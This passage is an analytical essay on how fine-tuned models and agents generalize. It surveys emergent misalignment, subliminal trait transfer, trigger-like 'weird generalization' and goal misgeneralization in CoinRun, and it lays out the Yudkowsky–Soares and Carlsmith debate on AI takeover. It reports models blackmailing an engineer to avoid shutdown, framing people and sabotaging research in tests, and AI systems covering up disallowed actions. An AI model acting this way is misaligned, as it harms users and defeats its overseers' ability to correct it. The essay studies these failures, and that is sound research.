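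Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the control experiments in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team removed the flaws from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example for a computer security class. So it mattered whether the answer deceived the person who asked for it, not just whether the code was insecure. People would probably make the same distinction, and think worse of a programmer who slips flaws into a beginner's code than of one who supplies them to a student on request.

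Weaker models showed much less of the effect with this dataset. Evans suspects that they didn't fully represent what was wrong with the answers. To see the problem, a model has to spot the flaw, notice that the user didn't ask for it, and realize that someone could use it to exploit the user.

Even the stronger models didn't change completely. The same model may give a misaligned answer to a question once and an ordinary answer the next time, and repeating the training on the same data produces models that are misaligned to different degrees. Later datasets produced misaligned answers more often than insecure code did. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports small models whose answers were misaligned 40 per cent of the time and coherent 99 per cent, compared with 6 and 69 per cent in earlier work. The effect appeared in three model families, including in a model with only half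 a billion weights.

These percentages depend on how researchers score the answers. The grader is usually another language model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the grader or threshold substantially shifts the scores for identical answers. Some answers may also count as misaligned only because the subject of the training turns up where it doesn't belong. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* gives the example of a model that learned to give risky financial advice and offers more of it when a user asks, "What is your wish?" That is different from a model that expresses hostility to humans on every subject. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the responses.

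### The narrow lesson is harder to learn

Before announcing the result, Evans and his colleagues described the training to other researchers and asked them what would happen. The researchers didn't expect broad misalignment. Evans calls the survey a little one, but the team pre-registered it, putting the plan on record beforehand. The survey shows that experts didn't foresee what this network would do. But nobody asked them to continue the examples themselves, so it can't tell us whether people would draw a narrower lesson.

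In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) took the failed forecast as a sign of how poorly researchers understand the inductive biases of language models. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions, and about 40 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

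The researchers first tried to keep the lesson narrow by adding good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Reducing the share to a twelfth removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow lesson.

What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

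total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × (divergence from the original model on other subjects)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to each possible next word, and it is zero when they agree exactly. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker one, a model could look just as narrow, but the broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to its weights. So networks of this kind can represent the narrow lesson, but ordinary training doesn't arrive at it.

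To find out why, Soligo and colleagues measured the efficiency and stability of each solution. An efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change to the original weights. The size of a change is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared adjustments to the weights. They scaled each change up and down and recorded the loss on the training examples at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, typically with a smaller norm. Similarly, the learner that fitted cubics to three points ended at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares.

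For stability, they disturbed each solution and recorded how fast the loss on the training examples rose. If x is the change that fine-tuning made, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much of it to mix in. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every level of noise. In another test, they started from a model that had learned the narrow lesson, removed the penalty and went on training. The model drifted back to the broad solution, although it already gave bad medical advice.

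The broad solution fits even the medical examples better, which is odd because both solutions give bad advice there. One possible reason is that confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. If a model gives the training answer a probability p, the loss is −log p. Suppose a broadly misaligned model gives every bad medical answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. A narrow model must first identify the question as medical. Suppose it does so 95% of the time and then gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, but gives it only 0.001 the rest of the time. Its average probability is higher, about 0.86, but so is its average loss, at 0.45. This may not be the whole explanation, because a good language model should seldom fail to identify a medical question.

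### Other influences on the effect

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They trained a model on risky financial advice many times, each time with a different schedule for the size of the training steps. No run clearly fitted the financial examples as well as the others while behaving better elsewhere, as a run that had learned the narrow lesson would have. When the test had at least 200 questions, no run's behavior scored more than about four points out of 100 better than that of a run with a higher training loss. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted its narrow examples, the more misaligned its other answers became.

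The misalignment was uneven, however. In one case the average harmlessness of a model's answers ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict these differences from the model's internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning. The prediction accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in the later scores. How far a lesson spreads therefore depends partly on which questions the model already represented in similar ways. This is something like what Quine meant by a sense of similarity, though nobody has compared it with the human one here.

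One of their results fits badly with the idea that the model is learning to be malicious. They took chemistry questions from a public website and trained one model on the lowest-rated answers and another on the highest-rated. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the high-rated ones caused some too. A student who read a few thousand good chemistry answers would not become less kind. Perhaps any further training makes a model lose some of what its developers taught it about conduct. That can't explain everything, because Evans says in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the same research, that the effect also appears in models not yet trained on human preferences.

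### Old names for birds

A narrow lesson can spread even when it contains nothing harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for a species of bird and the assistant gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. Afterwards the model often answered unrelated questions as if it were still the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

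The researchers came across this by accident and then found similar effects with other data. A model that learned the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model that learned to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Evans says the bird-names effect isn't fully reliable and appears in some language models but not in others.

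Betley and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of probabilities, much like the one Tenenbaum gave for the number game. Let "broad" be the hypothesis that the assistant speaks from the 19th century, and "narrow" the hypothesis that it does so only when someone asks about birds. Then

P(broad | examples) / P(narrow | examples) = [P(examples | broad) / P(examples | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)]

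Both hypotheses predict the same old bird names, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the result depends only on the prior. GPT-4.1's training texts contain many 19th-century speakers, but presumably none who sound that way only when naming birds, so the broad hypothesis has a much higher prior. This is also a kind of simplicity bias, since the narrow hypothesis needs an extra condition. Betley and colleagues admit that they worked out the explanation after seeing the result and that it isn't a general method of prediction.

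A person might not treat the first ratio as 1. If someone wanted to teach me to talk like a Victorian, I would expect questions about trains, medicine and the Queen, and after 208 questions about birds I would conclude the lesson was about birds. If each question in a general lesson had a 1 in 10 chance of being about birds, the chance that all 208 were would be 1 in 10²⁰⁸, which should overwhelm almost any prior. But fine-tuning often doesn't use this evidence. Zhang and colleagues, for example, computed the loss only on the answers, so the narrow choice of questions didn't count in favour of a narrow lesson.

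If so, people and networks could share the same prior and still draw different lessons from the same conversations. How much people rely on such evidence is uncertain, because in the number game a model that ignored it matched people's answers about as well as one that used it.

### Politics from dry economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used training examples that many companies would consider harmless. They wrote 200 questions about economics and answered each in dry academic prose three times: from a free-market point of view, from a left-leaning one and in a balanced way. The answers were factually defensible and passed automatic checks for harmful content. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

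The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other subjects tested, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers on everyday matters such as holidays and food shifted less. Its answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right of where it had started, so balanced material isn't necessarily neutral for a particular model.

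Some answers were extreme. The model with right-leaning training gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time to eight test questions about its opinion of a group of people, and the original model never did. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

To separate what the examples suggest from what training adds, Graham and colleagues put five of the examples into a prompt for the original model and told it to answer in the same manner. On new economics questions, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, it usually shifted answers in the same direction but much less, and it didn't produce the extreme answers. The original model's knowledge of which opinions go together seems to set the direction of the shift, and fine-tuning makes the shift much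 larger.

The effect was weaker when the same answers had the friendly tone of a chatbot, and in a smaller model, Gemma-3. The average shift in Gemma-3 was 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 in GPT-4.1. On an outside test based on opinion surveys, both shifts were small but in the expected directions. The researchers chose the subjects by hand. A language model scored most of the answers, but a multiple-choice version that didn't need a model to score it showed a similar pattern.

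Most people would probably guess that a writer who favours low taxes and light regulation also takes a conservative view of criminal justice, but few would expect that writer to prefer turning right at a fork in the road. Yet after right-leaning training, the models more often chose right, clockwise and starboard, and after left-leaning training they more often chose left and counterclockwise. Their preference between east and west didn't change, so the cause may be little more than an association with the words "left" and "right".

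### Lessons in good conduct

If bad conduct spreads from a few examples, good conduct might too. Anthropic had found that Claude and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. They measured how often it took the unethical option in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

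The researchers first tried the obvious method, training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant does the right thing. This reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated the responses with extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its values and obligations, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant declined the unethical option in every example in both sets, but training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

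Without the reasons, the examples fit more than one lesson. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone may have rejected the idea or may never have considered it, and the latter seems to be true of many of the original responses. Stating the reasons removes some of that ambiguity. A human trainee would probably also learn more from a colleague who explained why she had turned down a bribe than from one who never took any.

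The most efficient examples were the least like the tests. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself has no temptation to resist. Three million tokens of this text (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, and the rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended character.

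Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about that statement and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The two could end up with different values, much as two people from different backgrounds might draw different lessons from the same examples.

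Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests whether training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems changes its later behavior. The effects of the documents about badly behaved systems tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, models scored about the same whichever kind of document they were trained on.

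Even the successful methods have a version that generalizes narrowly. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Later in the year, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Seven months before that report, Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods were only part of the solution.

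### Inferring a character

Many of these results make sense if fine-tuning changes what sort of character the assistant is. A language model has learned from the writing of many people and can continue text as any of them would. Evans suggests that hidden flaws in the assistant's answers are more likely to come from a generally malicious character than from one who is kind and honest except when writing code. People reason about strangers in much the same way. After catching a plumber in one deliberate fraud, for example, they usually check the rest of the bill.

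The characters that models adopt can be quite specific. Graham and colleagues trained a model on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, and it moved to the right on some subjects but to the left on the environment. They describe the models as adopting personas that depend on the details of the data, not a purely right-wing outlook, but add that the mechanism is still unknown.

But some lessons spread in ways that people could not predict by judging character. Evans's group made a model prefer owls and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They removed any that might be associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to prefer owls too, choosing them about 60 per cent of the time. The preference transferred when both models came from the same original network, but not when, for example, one was a GPT model and the other a Llama model.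 This suggests that the numbers contained no hint a reader could notice, since the unrelated model should have picked up such a hint too. Evans doubts that a person who developed a passion for owls would continue number sequences differently as a result.

In another case, the model took on a recognizable character, but the topics that brought it out were very strange. The group trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A person who noticed the pattern in the recipes might distrust the cook's advice about fish, but would hardly expect the cook to give harmful advice about careers at sea. Attempts to repair misaligned models can have a similar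 result. Evans reports that they often leave the bad behavior in place for questions that resemble the original training data, where ordinary tests may miss it.

On this evidence, I think the character reading gets the direction of the spread right more often than its extent. It explains why deception matters more than insecure code and why conservative economics leads to conservative views on crime, but it doesn't predict that the sea would be the boundary or that a quarter of answers about groups of people would be extreme.

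### What a comparison with people would need

Testing how human these generalizations are would require giving people the same examples. Participants would read the conversations without being told the experiment's purpose, then predict how the same assistant would answer the test questions. They should estimate how likely each kind of answer is rather than pick one, because a fine-tuned model's answers vary between attempts. Separate groups would need to see the control versions, such as secure code, or insecure code that the user requested. Medical or financial advice would be better material than code for most participants, since only programmers would see the flaws in code.

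The test questions should include some, like the maritime job and the fork in the road, where a judgment of character would predict a different answer from the one the networks gave. The researchers could then compare the whole pattern of answers across questions, using how closely people agree with each other as the standard for a good match. They should also compare people with the original model when it has only read the examples in a prompt, because the people would only have read them too. If people matched that model but not the fine-tuned one, the examples would suggest similar things to both, and the difference would come from the fine-tuning.

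Fine-tuning, however, changes the model's own conduct, so it differs from reading about a dishonest adviser. A second experiment would have to reward people for giving bad advice on one subject, then observe how they advised others on different subjects, without telling them whether the reward still applied. No ethics committee would allow real harm, so participants would have to give harmless bad advice, perhaps in a game for points. They would know, or soon guess, that the bad advice served a legitimate purpose. That resembles the computer security class, the condition in which GPT-4o's misalignment mostly disappeared. If the participants behaved well on the other subjects, the fair comparison would therefore be with that version of the model.

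## Would shared reactions make deviant goals rare?

Employers don't usually worry that a clerk who has added correctly for a month will answer 5 to 68 + 57. They rely on the clerk having much the same reactions as everyone else. If neural networks shared those reactions, we might hope to rely on them in the same way, even when they act for us. This hope rests on three premises:

1. Where researchers have compared them, networks' inductive biases largely match people's.
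2. The match extends from recognizing objects and learning rules to what a system pursues.
3. Mismatches that are rare among ordinary inputs stay rare among the inputs a capable agent meets or seeks out.

If neural networks shared humans' natural reactions, a system trained on good examples of what people want would rarely acquire a deviant goal, one that fits all the training examples but differs from the intended goal in other cases.

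Neural networks match people in some aspects of perception and rule learning but not others. For example, a model can make the same mistakes as people on silhouettes and still disagree with them about which objects are alike. Even if a system's answers matched people's much more closely, we still wouldn't know what it does when it has to act over many steps.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train systems that act. The system, called an agent, takes a series of actions, and some outcomes produce a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. In the simplest case, the reward is the only indication of what the task is.

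In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorizing a few of them doesn't help. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still competently avoiding obstacles.

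In every training level, going for the coin and going right had led to the same reward. The agent is therefore like the deviant pupil, except that it has continued a goal, rather than a series of numbers, in an unintended way. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one training was meant to teach. An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but through incompetence. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than such incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad results.

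To tell the two failures apart, they compared two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device here is something that follows fixed responses without pursuing a goal. Each sum gives the probability of the path under one explanation, with η weighting each goal or device by its prior plausibility. If the reward is low but the path is more probable for an agent than for a device, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, the same as for an agent that reached the new position. The probability was only 0.07 for an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical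 in larger environments.

A score alone can be misleading, because an agent running to the right hits many coins by accident. A follow-up named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it. An agent trained with a different method got the coin in 65.42 per cent of the changed levels.

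The agent had not quite learned to "reach the end of the level" either. Part of the system, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses its estimates to improve the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. Training on the same levels had taught the critic to associate reward with the end wall and the acting part to move right, neither of which was the intended goal.

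*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) studies a CoinRun agent that can ask a supervisor for help. When the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this state didn't represent the coin at all, so the agent couldn't notice that the coin was in an unusual place.

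### Would a person have gone for the coin?

Most people would probably have taken the coin, but they would have known beforehand that coins are worth having, in games and elsewhere, which the levels alone don't show. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by changing a game's pictures so that players could no longer tell what things were. In some versions, people took more than 20 minutes to finish a game that normally takes about two.

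A fairer comparison would therefore replace the coin, the wall and the monsters with meaningless coloured patterns, and let people learn only from the points. Some players might then run to the right as the agent did. Others might notice that one pattern was always there when they scored and, unlike the agent, try touching it when it appeared somewhere else. They would lose little by trying, even if they suspected that only the right-hand end mattered. Langosco and colleagues didn't test people, so this is a guess.

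Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and that agent could then find coins anywhere. But this fix requires somebody to think of moving the coin. Another agent was supposed to find cheese in a maze, but the cheese was always in the top right corner, so the agent learned to go to the corner. It kept relying on the position until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

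In some cases it isn't clear what a person would do, or even what the right answer is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Children learning a new name would probably have gone by shape, but nothing in the training makes the line a better choice than the gem. In another game, agents earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested them with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes they even tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many they had. People do something similar when they keep accumulating money they will never spend.

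A later study found that agents' preferences among new objects are fairly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained 96 of them on a second object afterwards. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, some with a colour or shape it had never met, and recorded which it reached first. To see if the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

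P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the rest. Training hadn't required this consistency, since the agents had pursued only one object at a time.

These agents generally relied more on shape than colour, unlike the one that chose the yellow gem. Preferences from the first stage persisted after training on a different object. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the final preferences. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. So a goal might be predictable even if a person would not have drawn it from the same examples.

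*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new situations. The result doesn't establish how often this will happen, which depends on the agent's inductive bias and what it learned earlier.

### Learning goals from human text

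The CoinRun agent learned only from the game, but a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains it to act. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), thinks this makes human-like goals more likely. People often compare AI training with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced creatures that want food and love and use contraception. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns concepts like honesty and helpfulness early, so they can shape its goals.

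Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with current methods would lead to human extinction. In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that learning from human writing makes AI systems more likely to care about what people care about, but say that this doesn't help much. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the spelling corrected, instead of the works of Shakespeare. The monkeys' chances improve astronomically, but they will still fail. The analogy shows that a large improvement may not be enough, but not that training a language model to be honest has similarly poor odds. Fine-tuned models tend to adopt recognizably human characters, which suggests that human concepts do guide what they learn.

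Another reason for doubt is that simplicity may favour competence more than it favours human values. Skill at predicting and planning lowers the loss in almost any training task, even a badly designed one. Good values lower it only when the rewards match them, and trainers sometimes get the rewards wrong. If the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreement to candour, a flattering model will score higher than an honest one.

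Feedback from the world also corrects mistakes about facts in a way that it doesn't correct values. Suppose a model has learned a wrong formula for the load on a beam. The bridges it designs will collapse in simulation, and a capable model can trace the error and fix it without help. If the model has also learned to make people dependent on it, that goal won't make its bridges collapse, and it has no reason to change the goal unless it already aims to have the values its trainers intended.

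This argument gives a reason to expect more errors in values than in skills, but it doesn't show that the simplest goal that fits the training is bad. For a network that has read about many honest people, "be honest" may be a shorter rule than "be honest except when nobody can check", much as the rule for plus is shorter than the rule for quus. How well the training examples reward honesty matters most.

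Training could also favour a bad goal when the examples do single out the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. They compare a simple but misaligned solution u with a complex but aligned solution v. For a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples,

log [P(u) / P(v)] ≈ n(ℓ_v − ℓ_u) + (λ_v − λ_u) log n

where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose that the aligned solution has a loss 0.01 lower but a complexity 50 higher. The learner then prefers the misaligned solution until it has seen about 54,500 examples. Gradient descent needn't behave like a Bayesian learner, though in one experiment small transformers did move from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training. In that case the simpler solution was the one that generalized, and the more complex one memorized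 examples, so a preference for simplicity can work for or against the trainers.

### When a search looks for the rare mistakes

Even if a system's judgements match people's on nearly every ordinary input, someone may deliberately look for the exceptions. Researchers do this with adversarial images, which are pictures altered to make a network misclassify them. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the same kind of calculation as in training to find how to change each pixel so that the loss goes up:

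x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the picture, ∇ₓL is how the loss changes with each pixel, and ε keeps the changes small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this method on a photograph of a panda. The altered picture looked the same to people, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Random changes of the same size rarely have this effect, so testing a network on randomly altered pictures could easily miss the problem.

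Some of the patterns that fool networks are useful clues that people ignore. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network would, for example, classify a dog as a cat. They labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns that led the first network to classify a dog as a cat must therefore also be present in real pictures of cats.

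These images also affect people, though much less than they affect networks. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that some of them led people to make mistakes when they saw them only briefly. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures altered to push networks towards different answers, and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even with unlimited time to look.

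Training networks on adversarial images makes them more robust. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent accuracy on adversarial images made from CIFAR-10, a dataset on which the best networks get nearly every ordinary image right. They estimated that people would get only about 90 per cent of the adversarial images right, because some attacks change an image so much that the original label no longer fits. Newer networks may do better, but this result shows how a small difference between networks and people on ordinary images can become a large one when someone chooses images to fool the network.

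The same thing can happen in a game. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes an attack on KataGo, one of the best Go programs in the world in 2022. Researchers found a predictable series of moves that made it blunder in ways even amateurs wouldn't. Two years later, engineers still hadn't made it robust against such attacks.

An agent that searches for good plans can end up attacking its own judgement in the same way. Suppose it considers 1,000,000 plans, of which only 100 are good by human standards. It accepts all the good plans and mistakenly accepts just 0.1 per cent of the others. That is still about 1,000 bad plans, so the share of accepted plans that are bad is

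1,000 / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 91 per cent

If half the plans had been good, the same agent would have accepted 500,000 good plans and 500 bad ones, so only about one accepted plan in a thousand would have been bad. Its judgement would therefore look excellent in a test with equal numbers of good and bad plans. With only 100 good plans in a million, its error rate on bad plans would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million for bad plans to make up only 1 per cent of those it accepted.

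A second judge with the same error rate could achieve this if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But different networks make many of the same errors on pictures, so a second network might accept many of the same bad plans. A human reviewer might be a better check if people and the network make different mistakes. If the network shared every human blind spot, the plans that fooled it would tend to fool the reviewer too, so a close match with people also has a drawback.

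These numbers are assumptions. A model trained on human writing may mostly generate plans that people would consider sensible, and a bad plan may fail without doing much harm. The risk grows as the search moves away from familiar plans. It also grows if the agent always chooses the highest-scoring plan, since a mistaken judgement can produce a very high score.

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the search would lead a superintelligent system to extreme options in nearly every choice, because it would have options that nobody had before. They compare this to modern food, most of which would have been extreme by our ancestors' standards. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system maximizing some quantity will often push anything that doesn't affect that quantity to an extreme. For example,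 a system that cares only about the speed of a delivery has no reason to limit the noise it makes.

Carlsmith replies that using a concept to sort options is different from maximizing it. A network may sort new photographs of cats well, even though a search for the picture it rates most cat-like would produce something strange. Similarly, an honest person rejects lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, without looking for the most honest action. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith accepted that generalization becomes more worrying when a system searches intensely, but hoped that a system could use honesty to filter options in this way.

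### Does a safe system have to be human-like?

Carlsmith sums up Yudkowsky and Soares's case roughly as follows. Current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. Such a system would most want a world that people would find worthless. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it most wanted, so building one would end in disaster.

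Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, and accepts for the sake of argument that almost any flaw in a system's values would be disastrous if the system optimized the whole future for those values. But even a system with perfect values would have a reason to take over, since it could then do more good. Carlsmith instead aims for a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which may leave more room for error.

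Suppose one system cares about honesty, and another cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second system is like someone who has learned a variant of plus. If honesty keeps the first system from lying its way to power, schmonesty may do the same for the second, provided the two concepts also lead to the same behaviour in the situations it actually meets. Similarly, we can trust two people in everyday life even if they disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as lying. When the concepts lead to different behaviour, the second system may act oddly instead of trying to take over.

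Carlsmith also questions whether a system that has some wish for power would try to seize it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many drives will probably have at least one that is never satisfied, and so will always have a use for more resources. Carlsmith answers that this would be decisive only if taking over had no downsides. A system might have such a drive and still hold back because it objects to the means or because the attempt could fail, especially if people have limited what it can do.

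Current systems' behaviour is evidence on both sides. Carlsmith complains that pessimists count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier. One commenter on the essay objected that a system that only wants reward would also behave well for as long as people could control it, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do once they couldn't. Carlsmith agrees that a system that deliberately misleads its testers is a serious danger and needs separate treatment.

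Carlsmith acknowledges other problems too. A system that pursues a difficult long-term goal may look for ways around its own restrictions. If it won't lie, for example, it may mislead people in ways that don't quite count as lying. The system will override a restriction that has too little weight when enough is at stake, but giving restrictions too much weight may make it useless. As the plan example shows, a filter that works on ordinary actions may fail against a system that tries a million ways past it. Carlsmith's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore most convincing for systems of moderate ability with limited options. Carlsmith says much the same, and still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems with strange motives.

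In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that some tasks do require AI systems to do philosophy as people do, extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases in ways we would endorse. The main example is manipulation. An advanced system that advises people will influence them in ways nobody has encountered before, and it will have to tell which of these are manipulative. There may be no objectively correct answer, only the way people would go on from the cases they already know. Wittgenstein's pupil also had to continue from familiar cases to new ones. An advanced system could probably predict how people would continue, but it might not be disposed to continue that way itself.

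Carlsmith thinks many of the worst actions, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, are easy to recognize without such philosophy. People could therefore first build systems that avoid these actions, then use those systems to help with the subtler questions. But people may need to address manipulation sooner, because a system that can help with those questions might already be able to manipulate the people it helps.

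In an earlier exchange on an online forum, one participant distinguished between kinds of tasks instead of kinds of concepts. On this view, an AI system can be safe at narrow tasks, such as playing Go, proving theorems and perhaps much of engineering, without generalizing as people do. Sufficiently open-ended tasks do require it to generalize that way, because otherwise a well-meaning system could cause a catastrophe without realizing that people would regard it as one. Dividing an open-ended task into narrow ones might avoid the problem.

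The other participant agreed that AI systems will probably generalize differently from people, but thought that catastrophic mistakes of this innocent kind would be rare. On this view, a system needs to perform well on inputs like those it trained on and avoid doing active harm on new ones. Human-like generalization isn't an especially promising way to ensure that. An AI system might start a nuclear war by accident, but people have come close to doing that too.
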